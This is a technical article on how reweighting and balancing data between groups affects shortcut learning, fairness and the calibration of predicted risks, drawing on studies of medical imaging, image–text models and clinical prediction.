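The jointly balanced distribution is the original one multiplied by Kamiran and Calders' weight. Records with the same group and outcome all get the same weight, so balancing changes how much the sick patients in group B count but not what their scans look like.

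Schrouff and colleagues then divide the input into three parts. In a photograph used to recognise animals, the animal's shape is tied only to the outcome, the snow behind it is tied only to the setting, and its fur colour is tied to both, because it varies with species and habitat. In a chest X-ray, fluid around the lungs is a sign of disease, breast tissue indicates the patient's sex, and the cardiothoracic ratio depends on both heart disease and sex. A developer has only the whole image, so they cannot simply delete the parts tied to setting or sex.

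How the parts came to be related determines whether balancing makes a model rely on the first part alone. Researchers describe these relationships with a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Schrouff and colleagues tested four graphs by adding artificial shortcuts to real images and texts. They measured accuracy both on data like the training set and on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the outcome.

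| Task | Training data | Accuracy, data like the training set | Accuracy, shortcut uninformative | Worst-group accuracy, shortcut uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with coloured noise | Unbalanced | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| Digits with coloured noise | Jointly balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Helpfulness of reviews | Outcome classes balanced | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 |
| Helpfulness of reviews | Jointly balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 |
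| Digits with noise and a cross | Jointly balanced | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 |
| Digits with entangled noise | Jointly balanced | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 |

In one experiment, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Noise covered the top of each image, and it was red for 95% of the low digits but only 10% of the high ones. In the causal graph, a hidden factor influences both the digit, which determines the shape on the page, and the colour, which determines the noise. Shape and noise are otherwise unrelated. Balancing worked very well here, and the network trained on balanced data apparently did not learn the colour at all. A classifier could identify the colour almost perfectly from the unbalanced network's internal features (0.996), but did no better than chance with the balanced network's features (0.486).

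**Reviews.** The second task was to predict whether shoppers had found an Amazon clothing review helpful. The researchers attached "xxxx" or "yyyy" to common words such as "the" and "my", and a hidden factor influenced both the suffix and the rating. Here the useful features cause the outcome, because a review's wording affects its rating. In the digit task the outcome caused the features, because the digit determines the shape. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.092 to 0.399, which is still below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Accuracy on data like the training set fell from 0.658 to 0.574, partly because the balanced model lost the shortcut that had inflated the first model's score. When the suffixes were uninformative, the balanced model was slightly more accurate than the first.

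The third experiment returned to the coloured digits and added a second factor, a green cross at the top left or top right. The cross was in one particular corner for 20% of the low digits and 90% of the high ones. Balancing removed the link between digit and colour, but the position of the cross still predicted the digit, and the network used it. The position also remained weakly correlated with colour (−0.16, compared with −0.60 before balancing), so some colour bias came back through the cross.

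**Entangled signals.** In the last experiment, the noise was red if the digit was low and a second variable, standing in for the group, was 0, and blue otherwise. Red noise therefore always meant a low digit, even after balancing. In the test images, the colour depended on the group variable alone, so half of the high digits had red noise. A network that had learned that red noise means a low digit would get all of these wrong, which fits the worst-group accuracy of 0.000.

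A smaller example in the same paper shows why equal prevalence doesn't help here. Put in medical terms, half of each group has a disease, and a certain sign appears in everyone in group B but only in the sick members of group A. Two-thirds of people with the sign are ill, and nobody without the sign is ill. A model that sees only this sign gives everyone in group B a risk of 67%. In group A, it gives the sick half a risk of 67% and the rest zero, an average of 33%. Group B therefore appears to be at twice the risk of group A, even though the disease is equally common in both.

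### The condition for success

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing works if the original data meet two requirements:

- Given the outcome, the useful features do not depend on the group. High digits have the same shapes whether the noise is red or blue.
- Given the group, the other features carry no further information about the outcome or the useful features. Once the colour is fixed, the noise contains no clue about the digit.

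A model that makes the best use of balanced data then has the same average error however strongly outcome and group are linked in the population where it is used. The proof assumes a fixed overall prevalence, so a developer may still have to recalibrate the predicted risks. This stable error isn't always the smallest possible. If the disease really is twice as common in group B, a model that also uses group membership ranks patients better, as calculated earlier.

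The cross and the entangled noise both violate the second requirement. The reviews violate the first. A review needs better wording to be rated helpful when the hidden factor doesn't favour that rating. Wording and suffix are therefore related among helpful reviews, although they are unrelated among reviews in general.

The condition is generally more likely to hold when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes signs on a scan. It usually fails when the features cause the outcome, as income affects whether someone repays a loan. The two requirements are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may sometimes work without them. With tabular data, a developer can check the first requirement by comparing the features of cases across the two groups, then doing the same for non-cases. This is much harder with images, because the useful features aren't available as separate columns.

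### A group that arrives with later-stage disease

The condition can fail even when the task is diagnosing a disease from a chest X-ray, which looks like the favourable kind of task. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a group whose members doctors systematically diagnose later, so the same disease looks more severe on their scans.

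In the earlier example of a group whose recorded cases are all severe, the shadow appears in 90% of group B's cases but only 60% of group A's. The useful feature now depends on the group even among people with the disease. Balancing brings prevalence to 12% in both groups, with this result:

| After balancing to 12% | Risk with the shadow | Risk without the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, mild and severe cases | 35% | 6.0% |
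| Group B, severe cases only | 45% | 1.6% |

Group membership still improves the predictions, so a model that can recognise the group will keep using it. Whether that is a mistake depends on the deployment population, as it does with prevalence. The figures of 45% and 1.6% are correct for a prevalence of 12% at a hospital where group B's patients also arrive late. They are wrong at a clinic that sees these patients early, and only data on milder cases would correct them.

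### Why balancing can interfere with regularisation

Balancing often leaves some bias behind, so a developer may want to add a second remedy, such as *regularisation*. Here, this means adding a penalty to the training error when the model's predictions differ between groups. Schrouff and colleagues used a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two distributions are. They found that the two remedies can work against each other, because balancing can create new relationships as well as deleting the unwanted arrow from the causal graph.

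Suppose two equally large groups of borrowers have the same income distribution, with half of each group on a low income, but their default rates differ at every income level.

| | Group 1, original | Group 2, original | Group 1, balanced | Group 2, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate, low income | 30% | 50% | 42% | 39% |
| Default rate, higher income | 10% | 30% | 16% | 22% |
| Default rate, everyone | 20% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
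| Share with low income | 50% | 50% | 53% | 48% |

To raise group 1's default rate to 30%, the weights give more importance to its defaulters, who tend to have low incomes. In group 2, the weights give defaulters less importance. The overall default rates are now equal, but group 1 has lower incomes on average than group 2 in the weighted data. Income and group were unrelated in the original data, so a penalty that forces predictions to be independent of group would not have changed how the model used income. In the balanced data, the same penalty pushes the model to use income less, even though income is a good predictor. Group membership also still helps to predict default within each income level, so the model can still use it as a shortcut.

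Schrouff and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that balancing can create a statistical dependence between a useful feature and the group where there was none. The same happened with the review data. On the original data, a medium or strong penalty kept accuracy nearly constant as the link between suffix and rating changed. On balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy less constant, and it was lower overall. For a task like this, they advise using the penalty without balancing the data first.

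The advice differs for the other graphs. For the digits, the researchers used a penalty that compares predictions only among images with the same outcome. It made little difference on the plain coloured digits, where balancing had already worked, but it greatly improved worst-group accuracy on the digits with entangled noise. On the digits with the added cross, it reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the network relied on the cross alone.

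These differences can help a developer who doesn't know the causal graph. In the CelebA celebrity photographs, balancing hair colour against gender raised worst-group accuracy from 0.314 to 0.674, still well below the overall accuracy of 0.839. Starting from a network pretrained on a large image collection raised worst-group accuracy only to 0.726, so poor features were not the main problem. Schrouff and colleagues then trained on the unbalanced photographs with the penalty. This nearly equalised the error rates, but worst-group accuracy dropped to 0.146. They conclude that another factor was probably involved, as with the green cross. Because the test set had only 400 photographs and results varied widely between training runs, this is only a reasonable guess about where to look next.

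### Balancing on the wrong attribute

A second factor is also the best explanation so far for a gap that Weng and colleagues couldn't explain, which is that models detected collapsed lungs better in men than in women on the NIH images. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a later study by Olesen and colleagues, which found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and the wires of heart monitors. The models were using these objects as signs of disease. Chest drains are used to treat collapsed lungs, so they are an excellent clue in old records but useless for patients who haven't been diagnosed yet. When Olesen and colleagues balanced the test images for these objects, the models did equally well on both sexes.

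Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. In one, the task was to detect pleural effusion on CheXpert images, with a pacemaker as the shortcut. They selected training images so that pacemaker and effusion were both present or both absent in 95% of images from one sex and 80% from the other. On test images where the two were unrelated, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 0.898 to 0.659. They set up the other datasets, of digits, celebrity photographs and online comments, in the same way. Across the four datasets they trained 306 models, applying four bias-reduction methods to many different definitions of the groups.

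The table gives averages over the four datasets and two methods, resampling and a form of adaptive reweighting. "Sex" stands for the attribute on which developers would notice a disparity, and "artefact" for the shortcut. In the other datasets, the attribute and the shortcut were features such as the colour of a digit and the colour of its background.

| Groups used for balancing | Accuracy, worse-off sex | Gap between the sexes |
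|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Sex and outcome | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| Artefact and outcome | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Sex, artefact and outcome | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Balancing by sex did not make accuracy more equal between the sexes, because the outcome was already equally common in both and there was no prevalence gap to remove. Balancing on the artefact halved the disparity. Balancing on sex as well reduced it slightly further, probably because the combinations of artefact and outcome contained different proportions of each sex.

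The method doesn't require perfect records of the artefact. Performance began to fall only when more than 10% of the artefact labels were wrong, and even then models trained with resampling and reweighting outperformed the ordinary model. Splitting the groups more finely did no harm, but balancing on random groups usually did. Alloula and colleagues advise against any correction, including simple balancing, when a developer has no idea what is causing the disparity.

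Their shortcut was much stronger than most real ones, and they knew exactly what it was. A hospital usually has no record of which X-rays show a drain or a pacemaker. But labelling a few hundred images for visible devices takes little work, and is sensible before balancing on sex or race.

### Image–text models

Most of these experiments used small datasets and one or two attributes. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test in a more realistic setting. CLIP models learn to match images with captions, and developers use them to label pictures and as components of larger systems. The researchers trained more than 150 of these models, each on a billion image–caption pairs from the web, with and without balancing.

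The bias they mainly target resembles a prevalence gap. An occupation such as "pilot" appears more often with pictures of men than of women, and a model can learn to use gender as a clue to the occupation. They wrote an algorithm that assigns each image–caption pair a probability of staying in the dataset, chosen so that gender is nearly uncorrelated with every occupation at once. This removed about 10% of the data.

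Balancing reduced the bias, but most of it remained. In one test, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed SigLIP, a newer image–text model, a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table shows the gap between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where that gap was largest.

| Test pictures | Without balancing | With balancing |
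|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

One reason may be the same as with the green cross. Even if "pilot" is unrelated to gender in the data, cockpits look like machinery, and machinery may appear with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers also tried balancing gender against a list of related concepts, such as "computer" and "briefcase". This made the models less likely to associate unrelated pictures with men, but it left more occupational bias than balancing on occupations alone. They suspect that the algorithm could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

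Balancing the final 10% of training was enough to change a model's general tendency to favour one gender, because that tendency depended mostly on the last data the model saw. The link between gender and occupation changed gradually, in proportion to the share of training that used balanced data. A developer who wants to remove that link should therefore balance from the beginning rather than rely on a short round of fine-tuning.

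Memorisation is less of a worry here than in the CelebA experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, because these models see each of their billion examples only once or twice. Balancing also did not necessarily make the models less capable. In the first experiments, it improved image classification but made the models worse at finding the right caption for a picture, mainly because it removed many pictures of people. SigLIP, trained on better-filtered data, improved slightly at both. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

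Google applied the technique in its next release, a widely used model. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that the old model matched random images with "men" in preference to "women" about 85.5% of the time, 35.5 points above an even split. In the new model of the same size, the excess was 7.3 points. The new model also differed in its training method and mix of languages, so balancing may not account for the whole drop. The figure measures a general preference for one gender, which had always been the easier problem, not the link between gender and occupation.

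More data will probably not solve that harder problem. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that longer training on unbalanced data strengthened the association between gender and occupation. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which audits a large public collection of images and captions, also cites research in which models trained on more data reproduced social biases more faithfully.

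### Removing group information from the features

Balancing removes the advantage of using group membership but doesn't prevent a model from using it. *Fair representation learning* aims to prevent this directly. In a common version, a second network predicts the group from the main model's internal features, and training adjusts the main model until those predictions fail. Jones and colleagues studied when this makes the main model more accurate, and part of their answer also applies to balancing.

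The method provably can't improve accuracy when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. If group features add no predictive information beyond the disease signs, a properly trained model already ignores them, so there is nothing to remove. If they do add information, removing them discards something that would also have been useful on the test data. The method can help only if the link between group and outcome is present in training and absent in use. The proof assumes enough data for an ordinary model to learn which features matter, so a very small dataset might be an exception.

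The experiments used the same eleven combinations of dataset and attribute that Jones and Glocker had used to study mislabelling, covering chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal photographs. Jones and colleagues treated the original data as unbiased and damaged one group's training data in three ways:

- **Prevalence:** they dropped half of the group's positive cases.
- **Presentation:** they blurred the images of half of its positive cases.
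- **Annotation:** they relabelled half of its positive cases as negative.

The study compared ordinary training with two versions of fair representation learning. Each combination was run from five random starts, for a total of 660 training runs. All the test data were undamaged.

When the training data were also undamaged, fair representation learning never clearly helped and often reduced accuracy, as the proof predicts. With damaged training data, it improved accuracy for the affected group only when the problem was blurred images and the model could easily recognise the group. It helped little when the groups differed in prevalence or annotation. When the group was hard to recognise, it made predictions substantially worse for both groups, perhaps because the same features revealed both the group and the disease.

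The weak result for prevalence is striking because balancing is designed for that problem. A likely explanation is that when a disease is more common in one group, its signs are also clues to the group. Removing every clue to the group therefore removes some of the signs, whereas balancing breaks the link between disease and group and leaves the signs intact. This can't be the whole explanation, because the second version of the method compares only people with the same outcome, which should protect the signs, and its results followed the same pattern. Jones and colleagues didn't test balancing, so their experiments don't show how much better it would have done. Fair representation learning did sometimes help with the blurred images, where balancing would have had no new gap to close because blurring doesn't change how many people in each group have the disease.

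## What balancing does to predicted probabilities, and how to correct them

Balancing changes a model's predicted risks by an amount the developer can calculate in advance. Suppose 100 people in group B have records that look the same, and 30 of them have the disease. Kamiran and Calders' method weights each case in group B by 0.6 and each non-case by 1.1, so the 30 cases count as 18 and the 70 non-cases as 77. A model trained on the weighted records predicts a risk of 18/95, or 18.9%, instead of 30%. For similar people in group A, where the weights are 1.2 and 0.978, the same numbers of cases and non-cases give a predicted risk of 34.5%.

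### How far each prediction moves

Dividing the weight of a group's cases by the weight of its non-cases gives the factor by which balancing multiplies everyone's odds:

predicted odds = true odds × (target prevalence odds ÷ own group's prevalence odds)

The target of 12% has odds of 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. The prevalence odds are 0.111 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the factor is 1.23 for A and 0.545 for B.

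| True risk | Prediction in A | Prediction in B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 12.0% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 12.0% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 55.1% | 35.3% |
| 80% | 83.1% | 68.6% |

The formula assumes that the model takes group as an input and has enough data and flexibility to learn the correct risk for every combination of features and group. It also assumes that the prevalences of 10% and 20% are true. If the gap between them comes from how the data were collected, the "true" risks in the table are wrong, and the shift may correct them.

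If the gap is real, the shift affects who gets treated. Suppose a clinic treats anyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%. The patient in group B with a true risk of 30% now has a predicted risk of 18.9% and goes untreated. The clinic's single threshold on the balanced model corresponds to a true risk of 31.4% in group B but only 16.9% in group A.

Balancing keeps the order of patients within each group, because everyone's odds in the group change by the same factor, but it can change the order of patients from different groups. For example, a patient in group B with a true risk of 30% ends up ranked below a patient in group A with a true risk of 20%.

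### Why an overall check can miss the shift

In the example with the shadow on the scan, the balanced model gives a risk of 35.3% to everyone with the shadow and 6.0% to everyone without it. These are the numbers of cases it predicts among the original 10,000 patients:

| Group | Patients | Actual cases | Predicted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 800 | 939 |
| B | 2,000 | 400 | 261 |
| Both | 10,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

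The predicted total is exactly right, and so is the calibration at each level of risk, since 720 of the 2,040 patients with the shadow (35.3%) have the disease. A developer who plotted predicted against observed risk for all patients together would see perfect calibration, even though the model overstates the number of cases in group A by 139 and understates it in group B by the same number.

The match is exact because the target was the overall prevalence and the shadow is equally informative in both groups. Real data will match less closely, but the errors in the two groups will still tend to cancel out. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighting left overall accuracy almost unchanged although it shifted errors from one group to the other. With a target of 5% or 50%, the average prediction across everyone would be clearly wrong, and the same check would show the error.

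### When the model can only guess the group

The factors of 1.23 and 0.545 apply in full only if the model's input identifies the group. If the input contains no information about the group, the model predicts a 35% risk for everyone with the shadow, whether it is trained on the original or the balanced records.

Most images fall in between. If a patient's scan shows the shadow and other features make them 90% likely to belong to group B, the unbalanced model predicts 48% and the balanced model 35%, so balancing multiplies the odds by 0.59 rather than 0.545. The shift therefore varies between patients in the same group and is largest for those whose group is easiest to recognise.

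### Reversing the shift

To recover the original risk, the developer turns the factor upside down:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (own group's prevalence odds ÷ target prevalence odds)

The group B patient's prediction of 18.9% is equivalent to odds of 0.234. Multiplying by 0.25/0.136, or 1.83, gives 0.429, which is a risk of 30%. The group A patient's prediction of 34.5% is equivalent to odds of 0.526, and multiplying by 0.815 gives the same 0.429.

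This correction restores the difference that balancing removed between the groups. If a developer balances the data and then corrects with the original training prevalences, the predictions will match those of a model trained without balancing, apart from sampling noise. The correction is more useful with prevalences from another source, but then the developer has to decide which prevalences are true. The table shows how the correction affects the patient in group B with a prediction of 18.9%.

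| Assumed true prevalence in B | Corrected risk | Treated at a 20% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as recorded | 30.0% | Yes |
| 14%, from a survey | 21.8% | Yes |
| 12%, same as the target | 18.9% | No |
| 10%, same as group A | 16.0% | No |

Only outside evidence about the gap can settle which row is right.

Correcting a balanced model has one advantage over never balancing. It separates what the scan shows from how common the disease is, so a hospital can enter its own prevalence for each group and update those figures when they change. But the hospital has to know each patient's group when the model makes its prediction.

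The correction can work even when the model can't identify a patient's group, as long as the signs of disease are equally informative in both groups. The prediction of 35% for everyone with the shadow becomes 31% in group A and 50% in group B, which are the correct figures. The correction works less well if the signs differ, because the formula adjusts only for prevalence. Suppose again that all of group B's cases are severe, so that 90% of them have the shadow. A balanced model that can't identify the group predicts 37.5% for everyone with the shadow, and the correction changes this to 33% in group A and 52% in group B. The correct figures are 31% and 60%.

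### Evidence from balancing outcome classes

The best evidence on how balancing affects calibration comes from a related intervention, in which developers equalise the numbers of cases and non-cases regardless of group. In the running example, this raises the overall prevalence from 12% to 50% and multiplies everyone's predicted odds by 7.3. A patient at the average risk of 12% gets a prediction of 50%, and one with a risk of 30% gets 76%.

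Researchers usually measure this error with the *calibration intercept*, the number that must be added to the natural logarithm of everyone's predicted odds to make the average prediction correct. Zero is ideal, and a negative number means the predictions are too high. If balancing multiplies the odds by a known factor, the intercept should be minus the natural logarithm of that factor, so the formula can be tested against published results.

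The formula predicted the results of an ovarian cancer case study well. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) used logistic regression to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. In the training set of 2,695 women, 19.2% had a malignant tumour, so balancing the classes should multiply the odds by 4.2 and produce a calibration intercept of −1.44. The observed intercepts ranged from −1.32 with SMOTE, which adds synthetic cases, to −1.50 with undersampling, compared with about 0.05 without balancing. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing.

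At a threshold of 50%, the unbalanced model detected only 31% of malignant tumours, while the balanced models detected 69% to 75%. Lowering the unbalanced model's threshold to 19.2% had much the same effect as balancing because, by the formula, a prediction of 50% from the balanced model corresponds to a prediction of 19.2% from the unbalanced one.

The unbalanced model's predictions, unlike the balanced model's, can still be read as actual risks of cancer, so a doctor can choose a threshold by weighing the harm of missing a cancer against the harm of an unnecessary referral. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that, at thresholds of 30% or more, using a balanced model would be worse than referring nobody, because it would send so many women with benign tumours for specialist surgery.

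Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients and eight types of model. They measured overall accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a case and 0 for a non-case), so lower scores are better. Balancing raised the median Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. AUROC did not generally improve, with median changes between −0.01 and zero.

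Andersen and colleagues' results also show where the formula stops working. In the table, the expected intercept comes from the formula, and the other columns give the intercepts they reported.

| Outcome and model | Expected | Undersampling | Copying cases | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
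| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The formula predicts the effect of undersampling well for every model here, and the effect of all three methods well for logistic regression. It can greatly overstate the effect of adding cases to a flexible model's training data. This is probably because a flexible model can fit the copied or synthetic cases closely without raising its predictions for other patients. Similarly, the large networks in the CelebA experiments fitted their training photographs, which made the weights ineffective.

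In one exception to the finding on AUROC, undersampling raised the AUROC of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) from 0.88 to 0.91 for low blood sugar in intensive care. But the Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118, so the better ranking came with much worse probabilities. In the data on cardiovascular deaths, the model without balancing was already unsound, with an intercept of −3.30, so we can learn little about balancing from that comparison. Andersen and colleagues balanced the data only to equal numbers of cases and non-cases, and a milder ratio would shift the predictions less.

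### When recalibration works

A developer who doesn't trust the formula can estimate the correction from data instead. The simplest correction adds the same number to everyone's log odds so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, this brought the median calibration intercept of the balanced logistic models back to between −0.07 and 0.03, with one exception, where undersampling had left about 25 cases to fit a model with 24 predictors.

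Predictions can be right on average but individually too extreme or too cautious, which the *calibration slope* measures. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low, and a slope above 1 means that all the predictions are too close to the average. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) examined the calibration intercept and slope in 18 simulated scenarios, with 2,000 datasets in each and 30 combinations of balancing method and algorithm. Adding one number corrected the intercept every time but left the slope unchanged. When only 2% of patients had the outcome, copying cases or using SMOTE made the slope worse for nearly every algorithm.

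Carriero and colleagues also found a few cases where balancing helped. Undersampling followed by recalibration slightly improved calibration for random forests and support vector machines in some of the scenarios with rarer outcomes, as did copying cases for random forests. However, they fitted the recalibration on the same data they used to judge it, so these results are probably a little optimistic.

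The formula is also unreliable for random forests. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, predicted wildfires in a region of Alberta, where only 0.06% of the training records (each covering a 10 km square on one day) contained a fire. They kept between 1% and 10% of the records without fires, trained random forests, and corrected the predictions with the formula. Across these sampling rates and different values of a technical setting of the forest, the largest estimate of the expected number of fires was more than 40% above the smallest, though neither choice should affect the estimate.

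Part of the cause is that a large correction magnifies small errors. In a simulation where Phelps and colleagues kept 3% of the non-cases, the highest predictions of two forests were 0.984 and 0.952 before correction, and 0.649 and 0.373 after it. Balancing groups usually requires a much smaller correction. The factor of 1.83 for group B would change those two predictions to 0.991 and 0.973, which are closer together than before. The formula is therefore safer for a modest prevalence gap than for a rare outcome, although a gap as large as the one in breast cancer between women and men would cause the same problem.

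The formula assumes that balancing changed only the number of cases, but SMOTE also changes the distribution of their features. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) used five public datasets to test how this affects calibration, sorting predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between predicted and observed risk. For boosted trees trained with SMOTE, the average gap was 0.090. Applying the formula raised it slightly to 0.096, while *isotonic regression*, which learns a rising curve from predicted to observed risk on held-out data, reduced it to 0.026.

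Liu plausibly suggests that the formula fails because SMOTE's interpolated cases distort the features of real ones. There is also a simpler reason. The boosted trees had a gap of 0.082 before any balancing, so SMOTE had added very little error for the formula to remove. The table above supports this explanation. For undiagnosed diabetes, SMOTE shifted the log odds by about 1.8, and the formula would have subtracted 3.2, leaving the predicted odds at about a quarter of what they should be. A developer can avoid overcorrecting by measuring the shift on held-out data first.

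Undersampling did far more harm than SMOTE or class weighting in Liu's tests. Its average gap over both types of model was 0.186, compared with 0.061 for SMOTE, 0.058 for class weighting and 0.052 for no balancing. The worst result came from a dataset with only 34 cases, where undersampling left about 50 records to train on. Liu concludes that changing the data does the harm and rebalancing the training objective doesn't. This can't be true in general, because in logistic regression a weight of 2 has the same effect as including a record twice. More likely, weighting raised the gap so little because weights have little effect on tree models that fit their training data closely.

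Random undersampling and copying are easier to correct. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, derived a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data and tested it in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. The corrected predictions were generally much better calibrated, and the models ranked patients equally well. Since balancing hadn't improved the ranking, they see little justification for balancing when the goal is to estimate risk accurately.

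People still balance classes despite these findings. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted more than 34,000 works that cite SMOTE. From a random sample of 300 applications, they estimate that 37% resample the whole dataset before setting aside the test data. The test data then have the same artificial prevalence as the training data, so the inflated risks appear well calibrated.

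### Why groups need separate recalibration

Balancing outcome classes shifts everyone's predictions in the same direction, so a single correction can fix them all, whereas balancing prevalence between groups shifts the groups' predictions in opposite directions. In the shadow example, the average prediction across the whole population is already right, so recalibrating on all patients together would change nothing and leave group B's predicted risks too low.

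The developer has to recalibrate each group separately, on held-out records that have not been balanced. Those records should come from the deployment population. If they come from the same specialist hospital as the training data, recalibration will restore the hospital's inflated rate for group B in the predictions.

Separate recalibration also needs enough cases in each group. With 250 held-out patients from group B, 50 of them cases, the estimated correction to the odds could easily be wrong by a third. At least for logistic regression, a formula based on a reliable survey may be more accurate than a correction learned from so few people.

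### Calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold

Correcting the probabilities also has a drawback, because it brings back differences in how the model scores the two groups. In the example with the shadow, these are the average predicted risks before balancing (or after correction) and after balancing.

| Average predicted risk | A, calibrated | B, calibrated | A, balanced | B, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
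| People with the disease | 20.4% | 34.2% | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| People without it | 8.8% | 16.4% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Everyone | 10.0% | 20.0% | 11.7% | 13.1% |

The calibrated model gives healthy people in group B nearly twice the predicted risk it gives healthy people in group A, which might seem unfair. The balanced model's predictions don't differ by group among healthy people or among sick people, but they understate group B's overall risk.

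Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this choice is unavoidable unless the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same prevalence. Otherwise, no model can satisfy all three of these conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores for the cases in both groups, and equal average scores for the non-cases in both groups.

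The reason fits in a few lines. Let p be a group's prevalence, x the average score of its cases and y the average score of its non-cases. Calibration requires the average score of the whole group to equal p:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

Rearranging gives y ÷ (1 − x) = p ÷ (1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the prevalence odds on the right must be the same too. The only exception is x = 1 and y = 0, when the model is never wrong and the left side is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal.

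Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. It uses *precision*, the share of flagged people who really are cases. Out of all the people in a group, the model flags a share p × (1 − false negative rate) who are cases and a share (1 − p) × false positive rate who are not. Precision fixes the ratio between these two shares, which gives:

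false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose a model has a precision of 50% and a false negative rate of 30% in both groups. In 1,000 people from group A, it flags 70 of the 100 cases and therefore 70 of the 900 non-cases, a false positive rate of 7.8%. In 1,000 people from group B, it flags 140 of the 200 cases and 140 of the 800 non-cases, a false positive rate of 17.5%. If the false positive rate were instead 10% in both groups and the false negative rate stayed at 30%, precision would be 44% in group A and 64% in group B.

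Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk. The company that makes COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. In the Broward County, Florida, data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants had a recorded new offence. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, this gap alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. These are recorded rates, though, and we can't tell from the identity how much of the difference between them came from policing.

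Balancing the training data doesn't get around either result, because both concern prevalence in the population where the model is used. If prevalence there is the same in both groups, a balanced model can be calibrated and treat the groups alike. Otherwise, the developer must choose which property to give up. Giving up calibration is hard to defend for a model that tells patients their risk, because patients and doctors will read the number as the actual risk.

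### The case for one shared prevalence

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (September 2026), Kina and Petersen argue that calibration within groups can be the wrong goal. Ordinary training calibrates each group to its own prevalence in the training data. If that prevalence is misleading, a model can be calibrated within each group and still depend on a shortcut. Kina and Petersen propose recalibrating every group to the same prevalence instead, which has the same aim as balancing but doesn't require retraining the model. They learn a separate correction curve for each group from validation data, weighted so that the group's cases and non-cases count equally.

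Kina and Petersen grouped chest X-rays by whether they showed a chest drain, rather than by demographic group. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, and it had misled the models in the NIH images. In the training data, 75% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a drain, compared with 25% of the others. Kina and Petersen tested the trained models on images that fitted this pattern (sick patients with drains and healthy ones without) and on images that contradicted it.

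| AUROC | Images that fit the pattern | Images that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| After recalibration to one prevalence | 0.73 | 0.73 |

On the contradicting images, the ordinary network ranked a healthy patient with a drain above an untreated patient with a collapsed lung about 77% of the time. Recalibration lowered the scores of images with drains relative to the rest, and the network then did equally well on both sets. It must have learned some real signs of a collapsed lung, which its reliance on drains had hidden. The fall from 0.995 matters little, since most of that score came from recognising a treatment that undiagnosed patients haven't had.

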